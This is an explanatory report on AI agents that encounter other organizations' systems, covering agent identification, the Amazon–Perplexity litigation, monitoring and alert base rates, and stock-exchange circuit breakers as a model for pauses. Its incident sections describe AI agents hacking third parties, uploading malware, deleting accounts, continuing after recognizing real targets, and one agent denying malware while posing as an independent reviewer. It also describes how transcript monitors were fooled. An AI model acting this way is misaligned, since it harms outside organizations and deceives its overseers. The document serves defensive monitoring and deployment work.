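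But *security.txt* does not oblige anyone to reply, and an agent that is cancelling another company's orders at 3 a.m. on a Sunday can't be left until Monday, as a report of a flaw often can. The contact point for an agent should be staffed at all hours by someone who can stop the agent without asking a manager. The staff on duty also need to be able to find a particular run from details an outsider can give them, such as a time, an account name or the run number in a signed request.

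The deployer should also expect false calls. A competitor could report an invented emergency to get an agent switched off during a sale, and the AISI exercise showed that agents can invent people. The person on duty could first pause the contested action, since a short pause usually does little harm, and then call back on a number the other organization has published. Companies that deal with each other regularly can exchange contact names and agree on a response plan beforehand, as Reid and colleagues recommend for data leaks. The law may separately require them to report some incidents to a regulator.

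### Whether identification helps platforms shut out rivals

A website that can recognize an agent can also block it, and Meunier and Major expect some sites to use their identifiers this way. This is a serious drawback when the website's owner sells a competing agent. The best-known example is Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops for its users.

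Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorized to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had "purposely configured" its software not to identify the agent (complaint quoted in ConsumerAffairs, *Battle of the robots*). Perplexity has argued that Amazon wants to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Amazon argues that website owners must be able to set the terms on which powerful and possibly destructive agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*).

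The courts have so far disagreed. On March 9, 2026, a district court sided with Amazon because Amazon had not authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court's injunction would have temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction. It reasoned that the main US anti-hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person," so the user accessed Amazon (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

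The ruling is narrow because the judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. On September 10, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach and, on September 21, filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). That is the latest known step in the case, which is back before the district court. No court has yet settled whether a shopping agent must identify itself.

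The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. One of Amazon's complaints was that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, so Amazon could block at least one agent that it said carried no identifier. But Perplexity's agent kept shopping despite Amazon's technical blocks, which suggests that staying unidentified sometimes works.

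The objection is partly right, because signed requests would make blocking easier and more reliable. But an agent that hides from a platform looks like an intruder, and the platform has nobody to contact when something goes wrong. Competition law, or contracts that specify when a platform may refuse an agent, would be a better way to deal with unfair blocking. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, sees no easy answer. He argues that website operators need the power to keep out hostile visitors but will also claim more of it than they should.

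Technical compromises can help a little. A deployer could publish its keys at an address that does not reveal its brand, so a site could recognize a returning agent without knowing whose it was. Reid and colleagues describe agents that prove a single fact, such as having sufficient funds, without revealing the balance. An agent might similarly prove that its deployer has a staffed emergency line. Platforms could refuse these agents too, so these methods protect a deployer only where platforms have agreed to accept them.

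The case also raises the question of who the deployer is when a customer uses another company's agent. An industry association that supported Amazon argued that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The practical contact point is the company that can stop or change the software, since a shopper using the agent can do neither.

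### When a misbehaving agent carries no identifier

The agents that others most need to identify may be the ones that do not sign their requests. An agent acting outside its instructions could write a script that sends unsigned requests, or log in with somebody else's password. It might also connect directly to a database, where these signatures do not apply because they cover only web requests.

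The deployer can reduce this problem by keeping the private key in a gateway, a separate program that the agent cannot change. All of the agent's traffic would pass through the gateway, which would sign web requests to permitted sites and block everything else. If the agent misbehaved on a permitted site, its actions would then be recorded in signed requests. Some companies may dislike producing signed evidence of their own agent's mistakes, but the same records would help them show that their agent was not responsible for an intrusion by someone else's.

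A gateway fails if the agent finds a route around it or if it is badly configured. It also cannot sign what an agent does from inside another company's machines. Websites should therefore not treat unsigned traffic as hostile or signed traffic as safe. Meunier and Major point out that most web requests are unsigned, and that you can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature. When a company investigates an incident, signatures can help it rule out the agents of careful deployers, but it will have to identify the others by their behavior.

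### Checklist for a purchasing agent that will meet strangers

Before release:

- Publish a public key and an agent description on the company's own website. Keep the private key in a gateway that the agent cannot change.
- Sign the type of request, the page and the contents of every order, and include a run number. Let signatures expire within hours.
- List the exact sites and accounts the agent may use. Block the rest in software as well as in the prompt.
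- Set limits per order, per supplier and per day, and decide above what amount a person must approve.
- Forbid the agent to cancel, change or delete anything that belongs to another party, even if the system would allow it.
- Publish a contact that a person answers at any hour. Give that person the authority and the means to stop the agent, and call the number one night to test it.
- Run the agent against imitation sellers, including one that lies and one that sends hidden instructions.

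When the agent meets a seller it does not know:

- Check the seller's signature or agent description if there is one, and record the result.
- Read public information and ask for prices, but share no passwords or customer data.
- Ignore instructions in the seller's pages and messages, and do not move to a channel that the seller suggests.
- Ask a person to approve the seller before the first order.

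Before each purchase:

- Check the current spending limit again, even if the negotiation began an hour ago.
- Restate the item, quantity, unit, total price, currency and delivery date, with the month in words, and wait for the seller to confirm them.
- Stop and ask a person if the terms have changed, the price has jumped or another agent seems to be competing for the same goods.
- Save the order, the confirmation and the run number where the person on duty can find them.

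## Detecting that an encounter is under way

A contact point is useful only if someone notices the encounter and uses it, which took months in the earliest of Anthropic's cases.

### What each side can see

The deployer usually has a transcript of the agent's written reasoning, its commands to its tools and the results. The affected organization has only the logs from its own machines, which cover things like network traffic, logins and changed files. If the agent deletes a record, the deployer can see the deletion and the reason for it, but may not know whose record it was or what depended on it. The owner can see that the record is gone and which account deleted it, but not why.

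In the second incident that Anthropic disclosed in July, three organizations each held part of the evidence. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's automated security removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the agent used credentials from its scanner to get into its database. PyPI had the package, the security company had the logins, and Anthropic had the agent's reasoning. Nobody connected the three until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts.

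A deployer's own records can also be false. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the intrusion at Hugging Face in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

Sometimes a bystander notices the problem first. In the AISI exercise, a member of the public suspected the agent's code, opened it in an isolated environment and warned the project that it contained malware. The agent, which was still running, denied this and then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, according to excerpts that Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, published from AISI's technical report. The public warning was accurate, but it was on a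 project page, where AISI had no particular reason to look.

### Signals to look for

A deployer's clearest signal of an encounter is contact with a host (a machine on a network) that is not on the agent's list of permitted systems. Software can check this without interpreting the agent's behavior, and a complete list produces few false alarms. One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets after it lost access to the assigned one, and checking against a list would have caught the first scan. But Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were off limits, and AISI had deliberately left internet access open.

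Trouble with the task can be an even earlier signal. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent went looking elsewhere after it had failed to solve the exercise or lost its target. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit, but a configuration error kept the quit command from working. The agent tried to quit seven more times during the run and eventually broke into a third party's machine. An alert for failed attempts to quit would have taken almost no effort to add.

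When two agents are undoing each other's work, a single action may look ordinary, so detection has to rely on patterns, such as repeated reversal of the same change. If a shared server's memory limit goes from 8 to 16 gigabytes and back three times in an hour, and the same two accounts make all the changes, two programs are probably working against each other. To detect this, the server's log has to record the old value, the new value, the account and the time. Before concluding that a rival is involved, the deployer should check whether it owns both accounts, since its own backup program could produce the same pattern by restoring old settings.

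Request rates that rise together are another warning sign, especially if few requests succeed, as in Anthropic's experiment with job queues. Whoever runs the queue can see all the agents speeding up, while each deployer sees only its own agent's failures increasing. Rates can also rise together for an unrelated reason, such as a sale opening at noon. A deployer can test this by slowing its own agent for a few minutes. If the other agent slows too, the two were probably reacting to each other.

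For trading agents, the simplest signal is a price outside a reference range. That range must not be based on the rival's current price. The two Amazon booksellers each set their price at a fixed multiple of the other's, so their prices would have looked normal by that measure even at the peak. Comparing them with the price of a used copy would have exposed the error.

Agents also leave accounts and credentials behind. During the attacks on the real company, Claude Opus 4.7 found that others had already been in the system and had created users such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for capture the flag). Anthropic suspects that other AI instances created them. OpenAI reports that in the AISI exercise, its GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token, a kind of digital key, that another lab's agent had left in public. An organization that finds a test-like account among its customers should therefore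 check for more than one intruder.

AISI was alerted by a very general signal. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the exercise began reading the agent's activity, and it found the malicious code the agent had submitted to the public project. AISI had no monitoring designed for the exercise, and it acknowledges that such monitoring could have caught the behavior sooner. If the agent hadn't used Tor, AISI might have been alerted much later.

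### Anthropic's review of its old test runs

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking exercises on July 23 and stopped them all that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By July 24 it had identified all three incidents. On July 27 it notified Irregular, the firm that had built the exercises, and contacted the three affected organizations. It published its findings on July 30, while it was still trying to reach one of the organizations.

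The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six runs had led to intrusions, four of them at the same company. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had detected anything. The receiving side can detect an intrusion, as Hugging Face did with AI-assisted analysis of its logs, but these cases suggest that deployers shouldn't count on it.

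The review also missed an incident. To save time, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the records, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from exercises that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered the January intrusion in them, which brought the total to seven runs. A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because the search never reached those transcripts.

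Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test by Irregular. Irregular attributed this to the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed three intrusions from May, also in tests by Irregular, and had known about them since July (Willison). One deployer's disclosure can thus be the best signal another deployer gets for detecting an encounter.

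### What the models did when their targets looked real

The three models in Anthropic's July report behaved very differently when they entered somebody else's system, though a deployer might hope that a capable agent would notice, stop and report it.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real but did not stop for that reason in any of its four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it deleted a user's account and kept going until it lost access. It raised the question of permission by itself in only 1.5 percent of replays. But when asked who had authorized the attack and whether the permission covered a real company's system, it always conceded that the permission did not.

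The internet was real, and Claude Mythos 5 briefly considered that possibility. It reasoned that uploading the package would then be a real attack and "NOT okay," but decided that the internet was probably simulated. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model the results from the run, one result at a time and in isolation. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for only about 1 percent during the run.

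Questioning was less useful with this model. When it admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. Telling it plainly that the host was on the public internet was more effective. In replays with that statement, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

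The third model, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Much later, it recognized the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. Anthropic at first took this as a tentative sign that newer models respond better. But when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. Google's model reportedly stopped in all three of its cases after determining that the systems were real. Deployers need to detect an encounter sooner than this, because each of these agents stopped only after it had broken in.

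### Why most alerts are false

Harmful encounters seem to be rare among test runs, which makes them hard to detect even with a good monitor. The base rate, the share of runs in which something is actually wrong, was 6 in 141,006 in Anthropic's July review, or about one in 23,500.

Suppose a monitor catches all six cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 141,000 runs. It raises 1,410 false alarms and six real ones, so only one alert in 236 is real. If a person takes ten minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes 236 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

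A second check can help a great deal, but only if its mistakes differ from the first check's. In the table, we assume that people see only the runs both checks flag, and that neither check misses a real case.

| Method | False alarms | Real cases | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, wrong about 1% of harmless runs | 1,410 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Second check, independent and equally accurate | 14 | 6 | 30% |
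| Second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 705 | 6 | 0.8% |

Real checks also miss cases. If each catches 90 percent, the two together catch 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), so on average the deployer would miss about one of the six intrusions but have far fewer false alarms.

One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, it flagged about 50 percent. A second monitor that read the same reasoning could easily have made the same mistake. It would be better to have one monitor read the reasoning and another see only the actions, or to compare the transcript with network records that the agent cannot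 edit.

A larger search produces more false alarms at the same error rate. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first scan removed about 98 percent. If the second scan had wrongly flagged 1 percent of the remaining 9.2 million, people would have had 92,000 false alarms to read.

Narrowing the search also raises the share of alerts that are real. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises from one outside firm. If, for example, 5,000 of the 141,006 runs had come from that firm, the same monitor, with its 1 percent false alarm rate, would have raised about 50 false alarms in them, and more than one alert in ten would have been real. The next incident could happen elsewhere, so a deployer should search the most likely place first and then the rest.

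A reviewer who has just closed 200 false alarms will probably read the next alert less carefully. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related problem in the company's training program, where automated monitors correctly flagged flawed training tasks but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI concluded in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

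### Live monitoring and later review

Live monitoring checks an agent's actions as it works, so it can prevent damage, which reviewing the transcript after the run cannot do. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that looks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the monitor detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that monitors of this kind reliably catch the behavior seen in its incidents.

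The time a live monitor has to act varies by case. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 and published its package at about action 1,400, which left plenty of time for a person to step in. Opus 4.7 began downloading users' email addresses only about 25 actions after it found the real company, which would take between 7 and 25 minutes at the average pace of these runs. AISI responded quickly, but an hour would have been too long here, so the software would have had to block the agent by itself.

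The main drawback of live monitoring is that it interrupts work. A monitor that blocks hacking in general is of little use in a hacking exercise. Anthropic's standard filters would have stopped all three of the July incidents, but they flagged more than 40 percent of the steps in each run, including many before the agent reached the internet. Another Anthropic tool, Claude Code's auto mode, evaluates each action before it runs. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's, possibly because that run looked much like a normal exercise. A monitor therefore needs information about what the agent is allowed to do, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise.

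Live monitors also make many more judgments, because they assess each action. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions would raise about 20 false alarms in a run of 2,000 such actions. To interrupt only 1 percent of such runs by mistake, it could wrongly flag no more than one harmless action in 200,000, assuming that its errors are independent. Simple rules, such as a list of permitted hosts, are much more likely to be that accurate than a model's judgment of whether an action seems reckless.

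Reviewing transcripts after a run does not disrupt it, and reviewers can use information that nobody had at the time, such as the name of an affected company. They can also compare runs, whereas a monitor that follows one agent at a time would not detect that four agents had attacked the same company, or that two agents from different departments kept reversing the same change. However, this requires that transcripts exist and that someone reads them. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. A random 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the six runs (1 − 0.9⁶) and a 10 percent chance of including the Mythos 5 run.

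OpenAI's monitoring system for its internal coding agents reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). That is quick enough for a short coding task. But Anthropic's runs lasted up to 34 hours, so a review that starts when the session ends could come more than a day after the break-in. Long runs also need reviews at regular intervals while they are under way.

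A deployer with a limited budget should start with the list of permitted hosts and an alert for failed or abandoned tasks, since both are cheap. It should keep all transcripts and network records so it can search them when another company discloses an incident. A model that reads every action is worth the cost mainly for agents that can do serious damage within minutes.

How certain a deployer needs to be about an alert depends on how it plans to respond. Suppose that pausing a run costs $50 and an undetected intrusion costs $100,000. Pausing all 1,416 flagged runs in the earlier example would cost $70,800 and could prevent up to $600,000 in damage, even though almost every pause would be unnecessary. The same alerts would not justify accusing another company or shutting down its accounts, because more than 99 percent of the accusations would be false.

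## Pausing automatically: what stock exchanges learned

Stock and futures exchanges have paused trading automatically for decades, often before they knew what had gone wrong. Their members are rival firms whose programs trade with each other all day and cannot read each other's instructions. Most of these programs are much simpler than AI agents, but their reactions to each other can be just as harmful. Failures in 2010 and 2012 shaped the controls that US markets use now.

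### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quotes the official account by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

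Tying sales to volume slows the program when the market is quiet, but it also speeds the program up when the same contracts change hands over and over. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the fund's contracts at first. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders and slower intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb an order of 75,000. When outside buyers became scarce, the fast programs sold to each other. According to the official account, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

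This trading raised the fund's sales target. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, a 9 percent target means selling 900. If programs passing contracts back and forth bring the volume to 20,000, the target becomes 1,800, although no new investor is buying. By 2:45:28 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

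At that moment, CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, automatically paused trading for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by CME's chairman, Duffy (2010). CME's software looks for chain reactions among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The software calculates how far the waiting orders would move the price, and it pauses trading before they execute if the move would be too large (more than 6 points for the E-mini). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading restarted with an auction, which uses the waiting orders to set a single opening price.

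Prices stabilized after the restart at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery began while the original cause was still present. A single case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing makes it likely.

The pause did not require anyone to know who was at fault. Twelve days later, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) still listed six working hypotheses and findings. A search for a program that was behaving strangely might also have failed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash in the same way as they had in the three days before it.

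CME's pause covered only futures, and some individual shares continued to fall. Many of the firms that normally offer to buy shares had withdrawn or left only placeholder offers, some as low as one cent, and automatic sell orders traded against those offers. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in falling stocks, but other exchanges kept trading them at full speed. Some observers argued that the slowdown made the falls worse by sending orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. Others thought it had given buyers time to arrive. The preliminary report did not settle the question, but regulators soon required all markets to pause a stock together.

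### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, involved only one firm's software. In July 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new software on eight servers that sent orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the on/off setting that had once activated this function, so orders meant for the new software started the old function on the missed server.

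The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out. It originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and did not retest the function. The server therefore had no mechanism for stopping when an order was complete.

On August 1, after the market opened at 9:30 a.m., Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion in shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion in shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

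Knight had received warnings. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the account's limit, and they could not quickly tell where the shares came from.

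Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If staff had disconnected it before looking for the cause, Knight would have lost some business that morning but probably survived with a much smaller loss.

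Checks on individual orders may not catch this kind of error, because each order can look normal. The problem was the number of trades, which averaged about 19,000 per customer order. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its system with those entering it. The same comparison would help with an AI agent. If a company tells its agent to buy 20 servers, separate software should block an order for a twenty-first, even if the price is reasonable.

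### How the controls work now

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires US brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. The checks must block orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a financial limit. Orders still waiting to be filled should count toward that limit, but Knight's position limits didn't count them. If a firm may hold $50 million in shares, already has $48 million and has sent orders for another $10 million, its holdings could reach $58 million.

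The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate meant to confirm compliance. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

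Brokers and exchanges can also use a kill switch, a command that cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It prevents new trades from adding to a loss, but it doesn't reverse past trades or sell unwanted shares. It can also block trades the firm needs to reduce its risk, so a firm should decide beforehand who may use the switch and when.

A firm that runs several trading programs may accidentally trade with itself. To prevent this, the firm puts the same label on all their orders, and the exchange cancels one or both when two orders with that label would trade with each other. Companies with many agents could use a similar check, for example to keep two departments' purchasing agents from bidding against each other for the same used machine.

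Price bands and halts apply to everyone in the market. The table gives the main triggers, from the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan (the exchanges' joint rules for single stocks), *Guardrails for Market Volatility* by FINRA (the brokers' self-regulatory body) and CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. The single-stock figures apply to stocks priced above $3.

| Market | Trigger | Result |
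|---|---|---|
| Stocks of large companies | Price 5% from its average over the last five minutes | Five-minute pause if the price stays there for 15 seconds |
| Most other stocks | Price 10% from the same average | Same |
| All US stocks | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt |
| All US stocks | S&P 500 falls 20% below the previous close, at any time | No more trading that day |
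| CME cryptocurrency futures | Price moves 10% within the last 60 minutes | Two-minute halt |

Suppose a large company's stock has traded at an average of $25 over the last five minutes:

1. Band: The services that publish market prices calculate a band of 5 percent on either side, from $23.75 to $26.25. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside it.
2. Warning period: The lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75. Traders now have 15 seconds to buy all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers can cancel. If either happens, trading continues normally.
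3. Pause: Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which every other market must observe. It can extend the pause by another five minutes.
4. Restart: The listing exchange reopens the stock, usually with an auction, and then the other markets may resume.

The warning period keeps one mistaken order from stopping the market, since other traders will usually buy a bargain within seconds.

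The band follows the price, so it catches fast moves but misses slow ones. A stock that falls 1 percent every minute is only about 2.5 percent below its five-minute average, so it could lose 45 percent in an hour without a pause. Market-wide halts depend on the fall from the previous day's close, so they catch slow falls too, but only when the whole market falls. In 2010, these halts started at 10 percent, and the May 6 crash didn't reach that level. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports a fall of over 9 percent, which would probably trigger a halt today.

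Exchanges will soon test price bands in a much quieter market. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca will start overnight trading on December 6, 2026, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026). The NYSE's overnight limits will be 20 percent, based on the previous close and the price at 7:30 p.m., as EconoTimes reported in *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). A five-minute average would be less useful at night, because a stock might not trade for an hour.

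### Cancelling mistaken trades

A pause can't help people who have already traded at an absurd price. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, but only where the price was at least 60 percent away from a reference price. If a stock's reference price was $40, an investor who sold at $16 got the shares back, while one who sold at $17 had to accept the loss.

Cancelling a trade can also hurt the other side. Suppose a trader bought shares at $1 during the crash and sold them at $30 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader still has to deliver shares it no longer owns. Traders who fear this may stay out of a falling market, just when buyers are needed.

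Exchanges chose the 60 percent cutoff after the crash, so nobody could have known it while trading. That September, the SEC approved fixed percentages for many situations, including those that set off a single-stock pause, and exchanges could no longer change them at will, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010). A FINRA officer now ordinarily acts within 30 minutes of learning of a trade, according to the exam-preparation site CertFuel.

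Exchanges can cancel trades relatively easily because shares and money normally change hands a business day later, whereas an AI agent's payment may be instant.

### Side effects of pauses

A pause can encourage the behavior it is meant to stop. If the market is down 6 percent and trading will halt at a 7 percent drop, an investor who needs cash today has a reason to sell immediately. If many investors do this, they push the market to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows with a mathematical model that a market-wide halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the limit and more likely to reach it.

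China may have experienced this in January 2016, when it began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closing the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market reached both limits on January 4 and again on January 7, when trading ended less than half an hour after the opening. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days. Investors were already worried about the Chinese economy, so the rule was not the only cause of the falls. But the second limit was close to the first, which gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended.

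Pauses can also spread when prices depend on each other. On August 24, 2015, US markets opened sharply lower. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a report by SEC staff, records 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products, almost three each. Many of these products were funds that hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. When some of the underlying shares had paused or not yet opened, traders found it harder to work out what a fund was worth. Some demanded a large discount or stopped trading, which moved the fund's price and could cause another pause.

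A poor reference price made this worse. If a stock opened without a trade, the rules at the time used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell as the reference price. Suppose a fund was worth $38, but the only offers were to buy at $10 and to sell at $40. The midpoint would be $25, so a trade at $38 would fall outside the band. The LULD Plan now uses the previous day's closing price or last sale in such cases.

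The evidence on single-stock bands is otherwise fairly positive. The SEC made them permanent in 2019, after studies by the exchanges and its own economists found that the bands reduced volatility. In the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the exchanges found no need to adjust the bands. The exchanges were partly judging their own rules, but they had years of trading data, and nothing comparable exists for AI agents.

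### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

An exchange has a single operator that sees all the orders on it and can stop matching them without the traders' cooperation. When two companies' agents negotiate by exchanging messages, either can propose a pause, but the other may ignore it. An agent can also move to another seller, much as orders may have moved from the NYSE to other exchanges in 2010.

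An exchange also records events in one sequence, by its own clock. Two companies may disagree by several seconds about when a message was sent, and one agent may send an acceptance while the other's request to pause is still on its way. A five-second pause would be useless if the companies' clocks were ten seconds apart.

Many encounters between agents, such as a negotiation over a custom software contract or a dispute over a server setting, have no reference price like the recent average for a heavily traded share. In such cases the trigger has to be a count, such as three reversals of the same setting or 100 failed requests in a minute. A badly chosen trigger will cause needless pauses or miss real conflicts, as the reference prices of August 2015 showed.

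An exchange can reject a member's orders, fine it or expel it, because members agree to the exchange's rules in order to trade. Two agents that meet by chance on the internet have no such agreement. Their companies could make one, but each would have to trust the other to follow it, or be ready to go to court.

A pause may also favor one side. When trading stops, everyone keeps the shares they had. But if one agent has just shut down another's program and taken over the graphics chip, a pause lets it keep the chip. Agents would then have a reason to act fast and call for a pause afterward. The pause could also cover use of the chip, so that neither side benefits while people sort out the dispute. Companies also shouldn't agree to pause their defenses during a suspected break-in, since a real attacker would continue.

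The comparison with stock exchanges works much better when the agents meet on a platform that someone else runs. A cloud provider can freeze a disputed setting, and a marketplace can hold an order. The operator of a job queue can limit each customer to one request every few seconds, which would have prevented most of the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's experiment. But a platform may compete with its customers, as Amazon does with companies that make shopping assistants. Such a platform should publish what triggers a pause and apply the same rules to its own agents.

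The controls that brokers apply to their own orders are the easiest to copy, because they don't require anyone else's agreement. Given what happened at Knight, these controls should come before any pause agreement with another company.

### A pause rule for two negotiating agents

Suppose a manufacturer's agent wants to buy 20 servers from a supplier's agent, and other sellers charge about $10,000 for the same model. Before the negotiation, the two companies could agree on the following rule. Nobody has tested it, and the numbers are only starting points.

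**Trigger.** The negotiation pauses if any of these happens:

- An offer falls outside $9,000 to $11,000 per server, which is 10 percent on either side of the outside price.
- The agents change the same term back and forth three times.
- The agents exchange more than 60 messages in a minute.
- Either company asks for a pause, which each may do twice a day without giving a reason.

The pause lasts at least 15 minutes. During the pause, the agents may ask questions and withdraw offers, but they may not accept an offer, pay or change an order. Any deadline shifts later by the length of the pause. If the negotiation has not restarted after 24 hours, it ends without a deal.

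To restart after a pause, each agent separately writes down the terms as it understands them and checks its current spending limit. If the terms match, both agents submit new offers before either sees the other's, and the negotiation resumes. If the terms differ, or if this is the second pause that day, a person at each company has to approve the restart.

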